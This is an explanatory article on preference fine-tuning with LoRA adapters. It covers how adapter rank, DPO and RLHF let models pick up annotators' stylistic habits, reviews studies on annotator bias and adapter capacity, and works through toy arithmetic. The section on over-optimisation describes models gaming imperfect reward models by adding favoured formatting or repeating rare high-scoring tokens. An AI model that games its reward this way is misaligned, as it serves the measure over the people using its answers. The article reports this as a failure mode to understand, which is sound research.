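# Overfitting to annotator style in preference-based fine-tuning, and how adapter capacity affects quality

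## How preference fine-tuning with adapters works, and what it means to overfit to style

Preference-based fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already write fluent text and its developers want its answers to be closer to what people prefer. To collect labels, they have people, or other models in their place, write good answers or mark which of two answers is better. Training then shifts the model towards the good answers. Retraining all of a large model is expensive, so many developers leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, whose size they choose in advance.

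A bigger adapter might make the model better, or it might only make the model sound more like the people who labelled its data. Some labellers like bullet points, some write at length, and some open every answer with a courtesy. A small adapter might have only enough capacity to learn the labellers' general preferences, while a large one could also learn these habits. Quality would then rise with adapter size, reach a peak and fall. This fall is called overshoot. No known experiment tests this directly by varying adapter size in preference training and measuring both how much style the model copies and how human raters judge its answers when they don't know which model wrote them. The available evidence comes from experiments that each measured part of this.

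### What an adapter is, and how to count its size

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, its weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry in those tables. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation instead: freeze each matrix $W$ and learn a correction to it that has a much simpler form. The corrected matrix is

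$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ uses each number to scale one direction in the output. The correction can therefore change the output in at most $r$ independent directions, no matter how long training lasts. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by $r$ keeps the early steps of training similar across ranks, which matters when comparing them.

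A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in models with about seven billion parameters, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 4096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example to show how few parameters LoRA trains. The combined size of $B$ and $A$ grows in proportion to the rank, from 8,192 numbers at rank 1 to about 2.1 million at rank 256.

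$B$ starts at zero, so the correction is initially zero and training begins with exactly the original model. After training, the developer can permanently add the correction to $W$, so the model runs no slower than before. Adapters also save storage: for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank-4 corrections to two kinds of matrix.

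An adapter's capacity, meaning how much it can learn from its training data, depends on both its rank and which matrices it corrects. Language models usually have attention matrices, which carry information from one word to another, and larger feed-forward matrices, which transform each word's representation separately. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives adapter sizes for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. At rank 256, an adapter on the attention matrices alone has about 250 million parameters and one on all the matrices has about 700 million, so two experiments that report the same rank can use adapters that differ almost threefold in size.

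Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA applied to every matrix at full rank can express roughly whatever full fine-tuning can. Biderman and colleagues found that, on programming and mathematics data, models trained at higher ranks learned more of the new subject and forgot more of what they could do before. That finding concerns skills, and applying it to style would require further evidence. Researchers often don't vary rank in preference work. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), a study of more than 300 training runs, lists adapter rank among the factors that affect results. However, it fixes rank at 64 for training on written answers and at 16 for training on preferences, so its comparison of the two methods also reflects a difference in rank.

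### How the labels get into the model

An annotator is the person or model that produces the labels, and an annotator's work can reach the weights by three routes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used two of them to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test, and they say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves.

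Imitation is the simplest route. The contractors wrote model answers to some 13,000 prompts (a mixture of their own prompts and ones that customers had submitted), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers word by word. This is supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$ and a written answer $y$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

that is, a penalty for every word-piece $y_t$ to which the model gave a low probability, given what came before it. The sum makes no distinction between a word that carries a fact and a word that carries a manner. If an annotator opens every answer with "Great question", the model reduces its loss by doing so too.

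The second route goes through comparisons. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and a preference pair records exactly that: one prompt, two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To turn such pairs into something trainable, most researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives every answer a score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

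$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces the score, and it is trained to raise the probability that this formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices. Anything that appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones can raise the score, whether it is a correct fact or a heading. The formula also has no term for the annotator, so a reward model trained on the choices of forty people with different tastes fits one compromise among them.

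Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on them, and then let the language model write answers to fresh prompts while a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO raised the probability of answers with high scores. In the usual form of this step the objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

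where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a saved copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a leash, and $\beta$ decides how short it is. Without it the model could wander off to strange texts on which the reward model has never seen a comparison and gives meaningless scores.

The leash uses the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

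$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two models would write the same things with the same probabilities. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, one samples answers from the trained model and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained and reference models give them. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. With the trained model as $P$, the penalty is heavy wherever that model writes something that the reference model would hardly ever have written. Lambert shows that imitation minimises the divergence in the other direction, with the annotators' text as $P$, which penalises the model for every turn of phrase that annotators use and it does not. KL divergence also doesn't take content into account, so a new tone of voice and a new set of factual errors can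 incur exactly the same penalty.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the third route, and the one that most experiments with adapters on preference pairs follow. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and used the fact that it has an exact solution. The best possible model under a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

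where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Turn the equation round and the reward becomes $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that term drops out, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning:

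$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In words: raise the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measure both against where they stood at the start. There is no separate KL penalty any more. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is still present implicitly, through the reference model.

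A small $\beta$ lets the model move much further from its starting point before the updates become negligible. The update from each pair is scaled by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so this factor is 0.5 for every pair. Once the chosen answer leads by 4 points of implicit reward, the factor has dropped to 0.018 and the pair has little further effect. To reach that lead, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 8 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and by 40 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

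LoRA suits this arrangement well. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model starts out identical to the reference model. The frozen weights without the adapter can then serve as the reference throughout training.

The preference pairs for DPO should ideally come from the model about to be trained, but many people use a public dataset whose answers came from another model. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model. This gives the model a second way to pick up style, because it imitates the chosen answers before it begins to learn a preference for them. It can pick up the style of both the writer of the answers, often another language model, and the person who chose between them.

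### Three faults that share the name "overfitting"

In the textbook sense, overfitting means memorising. The model gets its training pairs right because it has stored them, and it does no better than before on pairs it has not seen. Its score on training data keeps improving while its score on held-out data from the same source stalls or gets worse. Capacity directly affects how much the model can memorise, because storing examples takes parameters.

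Relying on annotator style is different from memorizing training examples. Annotator style covers features of form, such as length, layout, tone and phrasing, that mark an annotator's texts or choices but do not make an answer better for other readers. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset happen to be the ones with more headings. A model can then learn to favor more headings, which is a general rule that works on new prompts. It also works on held-out pairs if the same annotators labelled them, so the usual gap between training and held-out scores does not appear, and only other readers would notice the problem.

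Ouyang and colleagues also asked labellers who had produced none of the training data to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. These labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labellers did. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers call the experiment preliminary and GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. Among the training labellers, the largest InstructGPT won 85% of such comparisons. That lead is wide enough that the answers could contain a good deal of copied style without it changing many verdicts.

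The remaining sense is over-optimisation, which means pushing an imperfect measure of quality too far. Lambert distinguishes it from memorising. A memorising model fails at the same task on new data, whereas an over-optimised one gets better at what the measure rewards, even on new data, but the measure "was never quite right". The terms have been used loosely from early on. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says that training "eventually overfits" when describing what Lambert's definition would class as over-optimisation. As a summarising model trains harder against a reward model, its summaries improve at first, but then people like them less, until the reward model's scores run opposite to human preference.

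These faults can make each other worse. A reward model that has learned to score responses by their number of headings is an imperfect measure of quality, and reinforcement learning will then train the language model to add headings. But annotators' habits aren't the only cause of over-optimisation. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens because some accident of the reward model's training gives those tokens high scores.

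The three problems also have different remedies, which is the practical reason to distinguish them. More pairs from the same annotators will help against memorising, but will only make a style cue look more reliable. Stopping early limits over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared runs with weaker and stronger KL penalties, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. A stronger penalty made the run settle sooner, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The paper cautions that this result could be sensitive to its settings. If it holds, a stronger penalty will not teach a model the difference between a good answer and a well-formatted one.

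### Where style ends and quality begins

All of this assumes that one can tell style from quality, and people disagree about how to separate them. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as "largely about style", but devotes an appendix of his book to the case against dismissing it as "just style". How an answer presents information affects what a reader learns from it, and training that only made a model more pleasant to use would still benefit its users. He points to the Llama 3 chat models, which did very well on Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. He says the accepted explanation was their personality, as they were more succinct and clever than their contemporaries.

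Length is the hardest case. According to Lambert, preference training makes answers longer partly because average users often do like longer, more complete answers, and partly because a longer answer feels more thorough or trustworthy to someone who judges it quickly. Training then fits the average of many labellers rather than any single reader. Starling Beta, a model from 2024, climbed ten places on Arena after preference training that also lengthened its answers, and Lambert considers the added length helpful in this case. But so many models raised their scores by being wordy that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic rankings of chat models, added a correction for length.

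No list of features can resolve this, because the same bulleted answer about how to sleep better may be easier to use for someone reading on a phone at night but annoy someone who wanted one sentence. The definition above therefore counts a feature as copied style only if readers outside the group that produced the labels do not think it improves the answer. Whether they do has to be measured, and the result can change with the readers.

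### A toy example

In a hypothetical example, an annotator compares 100 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair has more formatting than the other, and the annotator chooses it in 70 of the pairs. A model that always predicts a win for the more formatted answer is right on 70% of these pairs, and it will be right on about 70% of new pairs from the same annotator. A second annotator chooses the more formatted answer half the time, so the model is right on 50% of that annotator's pairs, no better than chance.

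A model that had memorised the 100 pairs would score 100% on those pairs and about 50% on new ones, whoever labelled them, so ordinary held-out data would reveal the memorisation. The formatting model scores well on the same held-out data, and its score drops only on labels from people who contributed nothing to the training set.

The example can also show what happens when a model writes answers and does not merely predict choices. Under Bradley-Terry, a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, for the formatted answer. Suppose that every prompt has just two possible answers, one formatted and one plain, and that the reference model gives each of them half the time. The exact solution above multiplies the odds of the formatted answer by $e^{0.85/\beta}$:

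| $\beta$ | Share of formatted answers after training | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.69 |

At the smallest $\beta$, the model almost never gives the plain answer, although the annotator preferred it 30 times in 100.

This arithmetic assumes a model that can reach the optimum, so it leaves out the adapter's rank. Rank affects whether the model can fit the other 30 pairs. Once DPO has fitted the formatting habit, each of the 70 pairs that agree with the habit pulls with strength 0.3, and each of the 30 that contradict it pulls with strength 0.7. The two sides cancel, 21 against 21, and an adapter that can represent only formatting stops there. "More formatting" is a simple cue, and an adapter of very low rank may well be able to represent it. A larger adapter can go on to fit the 30 exceptions. If it learns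 that the plainer answers were the correct ones, its quality improves and it depends less on formatting. If it memorises the wording of the thirty prompts, its quality doesn't improve. More capacity can therefore either reduce or increase a model's reliance on an annotator's habits.

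## Models that learn who wrote their training data

Real annotators' habits are fainter than those in the toy example and are mixed with those of dozens of colleagues. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that a model can often still distinguish one annotator's habits from the rest. They fine-tuned all of BERT, a language model far smaller than today's, rather than an adapter.

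The study used three datasets whose examples came from paid online workers. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions about science, and CommonsenseQA has similar questions about everyday knowledge. MNLI has pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the two smaller datasets, five people wrote more than half of the examples.

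| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share written by the top five | Accuracy without annotator ID | Accuracy with annotator ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The last two columns give the results of the first test, in which Geva and colleagues attached the writer's ID to every example. An ID can help only if a writer's examples share a pattern that helps predict the answer, such as a tendency to make the correct option the longest. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

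They then removed the annotator IDs and trained BERT to identify each example's writer, choosing among the five most productive annotators and "other". They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken attributions. BERT reached 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA annotator, but stayed below 0.5 on MNLI. In general, it recognised annotators better the more they had written. It may not have relied on style alone, because an annotator who often writes about the same subjects is also recognisable.

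Geva and colleagues finally tested how well the models handled work from new annotators. For each dataset, they formed five groups of five less productive annotators. They held out all of one group's work at a time, trained on everyone else's, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group, by 12 to 23 points. The groups had only about 45 to 130 questions each, and the 23-point drop has a standard deviation of 8 points, so the drop across all five groups is better evidence than the size of the largest one. Accuracy fell for two of the five groups on CommonsenseQA, by up to 10 points, and for three of the five on MNLI, by up to 5.

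Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unseen annotators only because those annotators wrote harder questions. They held out each of the top five annotators in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If difficulty were the only cause, this should have changed accuracy little. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely moved on MNLI, perhaps because MNLI is much larger and its work is spread more evenly across annotators. They recommended keeping the annotators in the training and test sets separate, which is now called an annotator-disjoint split.

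### Individuals, instructions and choices

Some of the patterns in a dataset come from the people who commissioned it. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the sample questions that researchers had shown to workers for 14 datasets, usually fewer than a dozen per task. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples shared one short word pattern, and 61% of the examples the workers wrote had it too. For one dataset, Quoref, about 36% of the samples began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the workers' questions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues also tried instructions without samples on two datasets, and the pattern became much rarer.

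Instructions probably don't explain the drop on OpenBookQA, because the workers on both sides of the split presumably followed the same ones. This also means an annotator-disjoint split can't reveal a pattern that came from the instructions, since all the annotators would share it.

Parmar and colleagues also trained two sizes of the T5 model only on examples that had the pattern. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model's average score fell from 52.6 on test examples with the pattern to 44.0 on those without it. The larger model's fell from 54.5 to 50.0, about half as much. They suggest that the larger model had gained more knowledge and skill before this training. Greater capacity went with less dependence on a pattern in the data here, though they varied the size of the whole model rather than that of an adapter.

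How carefully annotators work also matters. *Cascading Biases* (2022) compared models trained on questions from workers who took shortcuts with models trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. When the shortcut was spending little time, accuracy on the remaining questions was 84.3%, compared with 87.4% for the randomly chosen workers. Training on a mixture of questions selected without regard to who wrote them gave 87.1%, so in that comparison, changing annotators between training and testing lowered accuracy only when the training annotators had hurried.

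All these workers wrote text, whereas many preference annotators only choose between texts written by others. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied people who only label, for example by judging which of two jokes is funnier or whether a post is hateful. They gave the model a short list of learned numbers for each annotator, and also tried a similar summary of each person's past labels. On four datasets with more than 50 annotators, these methods raised accuracy at predicting individual labels by 4% to 17%. Models can therefore learn habits of judgement too, at least when they receive the annotator's identity. Adding the ID to the text, as Geva and colleagues had done, made predictions worse. With one model, accuracy on an emotion dataset was 63.0% from the text alone, 60.9% with the ID added and 70.0% with the learned numbers.

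### Adapters trained on a single author

In 2026, two researchers each trained LoRA adapters on individual writers. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026; a different Deng) used 50 authors with at least 50 stories each from WritingPrompts, a public collection of short fiction. He held out five stories per author and trained one rank-64 adapter per author on the rest, using the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. He compared the adapters with retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged and puts passages from the author's earlier stories into its prompt.

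He first measured the probability each version gave to the real last 100 characters of the held-out stories. Compared with the model that had seen nothing by the author, the adapter raised the average log-probability of each word-piece by 0.473, which makes each one about 1.6 times as likely. Retrieval raised it by 0.060, which makes each one about 1.06 times as likely. The adapter beat retrieval for all 50 authors and on 240 of 250 passages. Part of the adapter's gain may come from a general shift from a chat assistant's prose to fiction, which training on any of the authors would produce. Scoring each author's stories with another author's adapter would show how much.

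Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then compared the adapter's continuation of each story with the one from retrieval, without being told which was which. The adapter won 64.6% of the time on sounding more like the author in its words and phrases, counting ties as half (95% interval 58.8% to 70.4%). It won 55.2% of the time on having themes and ideas closer to the real ending (49.4% to 61.4%), which is compatible with no advantage.

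The adapter may have learned form more readily than content, but the comparison with retrieval doesn't establish this. Retrieval is a strong baseline on themes because it gives the model the author's own subject matter, so the adapter could have learned a lot about an author's themes and still only matched it. The two intervals also overlap slightly.

The same study includes adapters that did learn content. For 50 invented users, Deng trained rank-128 adapters on about a dozen questions and answers about each user's life. On questions about events in a user's history, these adapters were right 56% of the time in one table and 74% in another, compared with 35% for retrieval. They were right only 9% of the time about events that had never happened, so some of the correct answers may only reflect a tendency to answer yes. Even so, what an adapter learns first probably depends a good deal on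 what its training data repeats.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, explain why form and content are hard to pull apart. They describe the texts of an author $a$ as a mixture:

$$T_a(t) = \int S_a(t \mid c)\, dC_a(c)$$

$C_a$ is what the author tends to write about, and $S_a(t \mid c)$ is how likely the author is to express content $c$ as the text $t$. The training data contains only finished texts, so an adapter can reduce its loss by learning either. For example, readers can recognise a novelist who always writes about the sea as easily by subject as by style.

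Their method tries to take the content out. They have a language model rewrite each passage as plain, style-neutral statements and train a first adapter on those. From each adapted matrix they take the $k$ input directions that this adapter uses most, collect them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and treat them as the directions that carry content. They then train a second adapter on the original texts, but first multiply the model's internal activity at those points by

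$$P^{\perp} = I - VV^{\top}$$

which removes whatever lies along the chosen directions. On three tests of recognising authors, the method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 29%. If adapters reliably learned form first, there would be less reason to go to this trouble, and Wang and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning on an author's works risks memorising passages from them.

### How far to trust the judge

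The 64.6% comes from a judge model, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. Deng repeated the comparison with two more judges and pooled the results from three questions, one about wording, one about themes and one combining both. Excluding ties, Sonnet chose the adapter 60% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, chose it 68% of the time. Amazon's Nova Premier chose it only 46% of the time, which reverses the result. Deng was the only human rater. He had a preference on 29 of 30 passages and picked the adapter on 23, but Sonnet split the same 30 passages 15 to 15 and agreed with him about as often as expected by chance. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Sonnet saw the author's real ending in the main comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter's log-probability advantage over retrieval shrank from 0.413 to 0.003.

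In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well judge models recognise style when the right answer is known. Given a sample of someone's writing and two texts by people, GPT-4.1 picked the one by the same author 80.7% of the time. When a language model had written both texts, but only one was meant to imitate the author, GPT-4.1 was right 67.8% of the time. BLEU, a simple score that counts overlapping word sequences, was right 63.1% of the time, a difference within noise. Deng's comparison is close to this harder task. Random mistakes by the judge would pull a real preference towards 50%, so the true advantage could be larger than he measured, but a consistent bias could push the measured preference either way.

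*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with a judge scoring about 97% on the top ten authors in each of two collections. The researchers think authors with a less consistent style are harder to judge. They chose not to use human raters because untrained people had done worse than models at judging whether two texts share a style.

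Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual well-known authors. The fine-tuned model and professionally trained writers then wrote short passages in each author's style. Twenty-eight readers with training in creative writing and 516 general readers compared the passages without knowing which were machine-written. The trained readers chose the model's passage about 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style and 58% for quality. General readers chose it 80% and 70% of the time. When the researchers only prompted models to imitate the authors, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers on both measures.

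This is much firmer evidence that fine-tuning can capture an individual's style. It also shows that learning a writer's style can improve quality, which makes sense when the writer is a prize-winning novelist.

### One scientist and four base models

Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, asked how large the underlying model needs to be. The data were 487 paragraphs from about 36 papers that one scientist wrote or co-wrote. Three small language models each paraphrased every paragraph, and Chakravorty trained adapters to turn the paraphrases back into the scientist's prose. He used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained each adapter at rank 8 for three passes through the data. Versions of the same paragraph never appeared in both training and test data.

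| Base model | Training loss | Test loss after one pass | Test loss after three passes | Combined score, 0 to 1 | Machine-likeness, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.694 | 6.24 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.691 | 5.80 |
| 3 billion | 1.18 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 0.691 | 4.93 |
| 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 0.695 | 4.45 |

The combined score hardly changed with size. It measures how close the text is to the author's writing and how well it preserves meaning and removes typical AI phrases. Its most heavily weighted part was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the scientist wrote the text. This stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 for every model, just above the point where the classifier is undecided. The adapters preserved the meaning and removed stock AI phrases, but they barely made the text more like the scientist's.

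Five judge models also rated how machine-written the passages seemed. Their ratings are in the last column of the table, where lower is better. The paraphrases averaged 6.85 and the scientist's own paragraphs 3.47. Larger models produced text that seemed more human, and the gap between the smallest and the largest is bigger than chance would easily explain. But the judges had very different standards, and one rated the scientist's real paragraphs as more machine-like than text a model had written from scratch. The study had no human raters and didn't test the models without their adapters, so it doesn't show how much the adapters contributed to these results.

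Between the first and third passes, test loss stayed level for the smallest model and rose by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 for the three larger ones, in order of size. Such a rise is a standard sign of memorising, though the largest model still had the lowest test loss throughout. The adapters also grew with the models, because a rank-8 correction to a larger matrix has more parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model.

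### When copying is not the aim

A low rank alone does not prevent overfitting to style. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) trained a rank-8 adapter for each user and tested the adapters only without style instructions, on the grounds that they "tightly overfit the historical style" and no longer followed requests for a different one. Deng saw something similar after training rank-128 adapters for 20 passes on a handful of each user's product reviews and ratings. The adapted model responded to requests for a rating from 1 to 5 by writing more review text in the user's style in about 8% of cases.

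All these adapters were trained to imitate a person's text. The closest thing in preference training is its imitation stage, but there one model usually learns from many annotators together, as InstructGPT did, so habits that many of them share will have more effect than any one person's.

Training on preference pairs teaches a model about the writer less directly. DPO depends only on how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one, so it doesn't consistently encourage or discourage a habit that is equally common in both, however distinctive the habit is. If one language model wrote both answers, much of its style cancels out. A preference adapter would pick up only the habits that are more common in chosen answers, and only as a side effect.

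## A sweep from rank 1 to rank 512, and how much an adapter can store

A small adapter may lack the capacity to store an annotator's style, which is one reason to expect it to copy less of that style. Thinking Machines measured the capacity of different adapters by varying the rank from 1 to 512 and comparing each size with full fine-tuning.

The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public collections of written answers, Tulu3 for instruction following and part of OpenThoughts3 for worked reasoning. Each run went through the data once. The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can differ between ranks, so they tried a range of rates at every rank. For each rank, their curves show the lowest loss that any of those rates had reached at each step.

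High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity. They kept learning after that point, but more slowly. Baseten (2025), a company that fine-tunes models for customers, found something similar when training models to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

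None of the Thinking Machines curves shows quality falling at high rank, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal such a fall. The model trained on each example only once (a single epoch), so it could gain little from memorising. The experiment also measured quality by log loss, which is what imitation training minimises, so an adapter improves its score by copying the annotators' mannerisms as well as by learning their facts.

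### More passes, and tests that ignore style

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for up to 16 epochs. After four epochs on their programming data at rank 16, the model solved 35.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. It solved 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, which equals the best result from full fine-tuning. A program's style doesn't affect whether it passes these tests, so the larger adapters had learned something useful. Rank mattered less on mathematics, where the best score was 62.4% at rank 64 and 63.4% at rank 256.

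Full fine-tuning also caused more forgetting than LoRA, which Biderman and colleagues measured with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Training on programming data left that average at 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. On mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning (0.567 against 0.559 after 16 epochs). They also had the models write 50 solutions to each programming problem and counted how many were different. The original model's solutions varied most and the fully fine-tuned model's least, with LoRA in between. Solutions would be expected to vary less if a model were developing a mannerism, although this count treats two programs as different even if only their spacing differs.

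The same study includes one dataset closer to everyday chat, the Tülu-v2-mix, which combines conversations with many other tasks. With this dataset, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning on MT-bench, a chat test scored by a judge model. How much a high rank helps therefore seems to depend on how much new skill the model must learn from the data, and it may need to learn little from a preference dataset.

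### Counting bits

Thinking Machines also used reinforcement learning to train adapters on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning, as the researchers had expected from a count of the information involved.

Each attempt at a problem gets one verdict, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. The run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the verdicts carry at most 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter after long training on synthetic data. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

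An attempt may contain thousands of words, and the training step depends on all of them. They don't count towards the total because the model wrote them itself, and so they reveal nothing new about what the reward favours. The update is $G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}$, where $S$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability and $\mathrm{Adv}$, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the attempt turned out. Given the training so far, $S$ does not depend on the reward function $R$, so

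$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

The left side is the information that the update carries about the reward function. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how many different values the advantage can take and how evenly probability is spread across them. With two equally likely values, the entropy is one bit.

Imitation supplies far more information, because every word of the answer is a target. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss at around one bit per word-piece, so memorising a dataset takes at most about that much capacity per word-piece. Learning only the general patterns in the data should take less.

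The same arithmetic gives small numbers for preference data. Each label picks one of two answers, so the labels in a dataset of 60,000 pairs carry at most 60,000 bits, one-fiftieth of the number of parameters in the rank-1 adapter. If the more formatted answer wins 70% of the time, as in the earlier toy example, an encoding that uses this fact needs only 0.88 bits per label, or about 53,000 in total. In principle, even a rank-1 adapter could store every label in the dataset, including the mistaken ones, though training might not find such a solution.

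This count doesn't limit how much style DPO can learn. Differentiating the DPO loss for a single pair gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The label determines which answer gets the plus sign and which gets the minus sign. The content of both gradients comes from the words of the answers. If another model or a person wrote those answers, the words also carry information about the writer, which a count of the labels doesn't include.

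Suppose each answer in the 60,000 pairs has 300 word-pieces. At one bit per word-piece, the text amounts to some 36 million bits:

| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Labels of 60,000 pairs | at most 60,000 bits |
| Text of both answers in every pair | 36 million bits |
| What a rank-1 adapter could hold | 6 million bits |
| What a rank-8 adapter could hold | 48 million bits |

DPO trains the model only to separate the chosen texts from the rejected ones, not to reproduce them, and whatever the two answers share tends to cancel out. The model will therefore absorb much less than 36 million bits. The true figure is somewhere between the first two rows, but the number of labels doesn't determine it.

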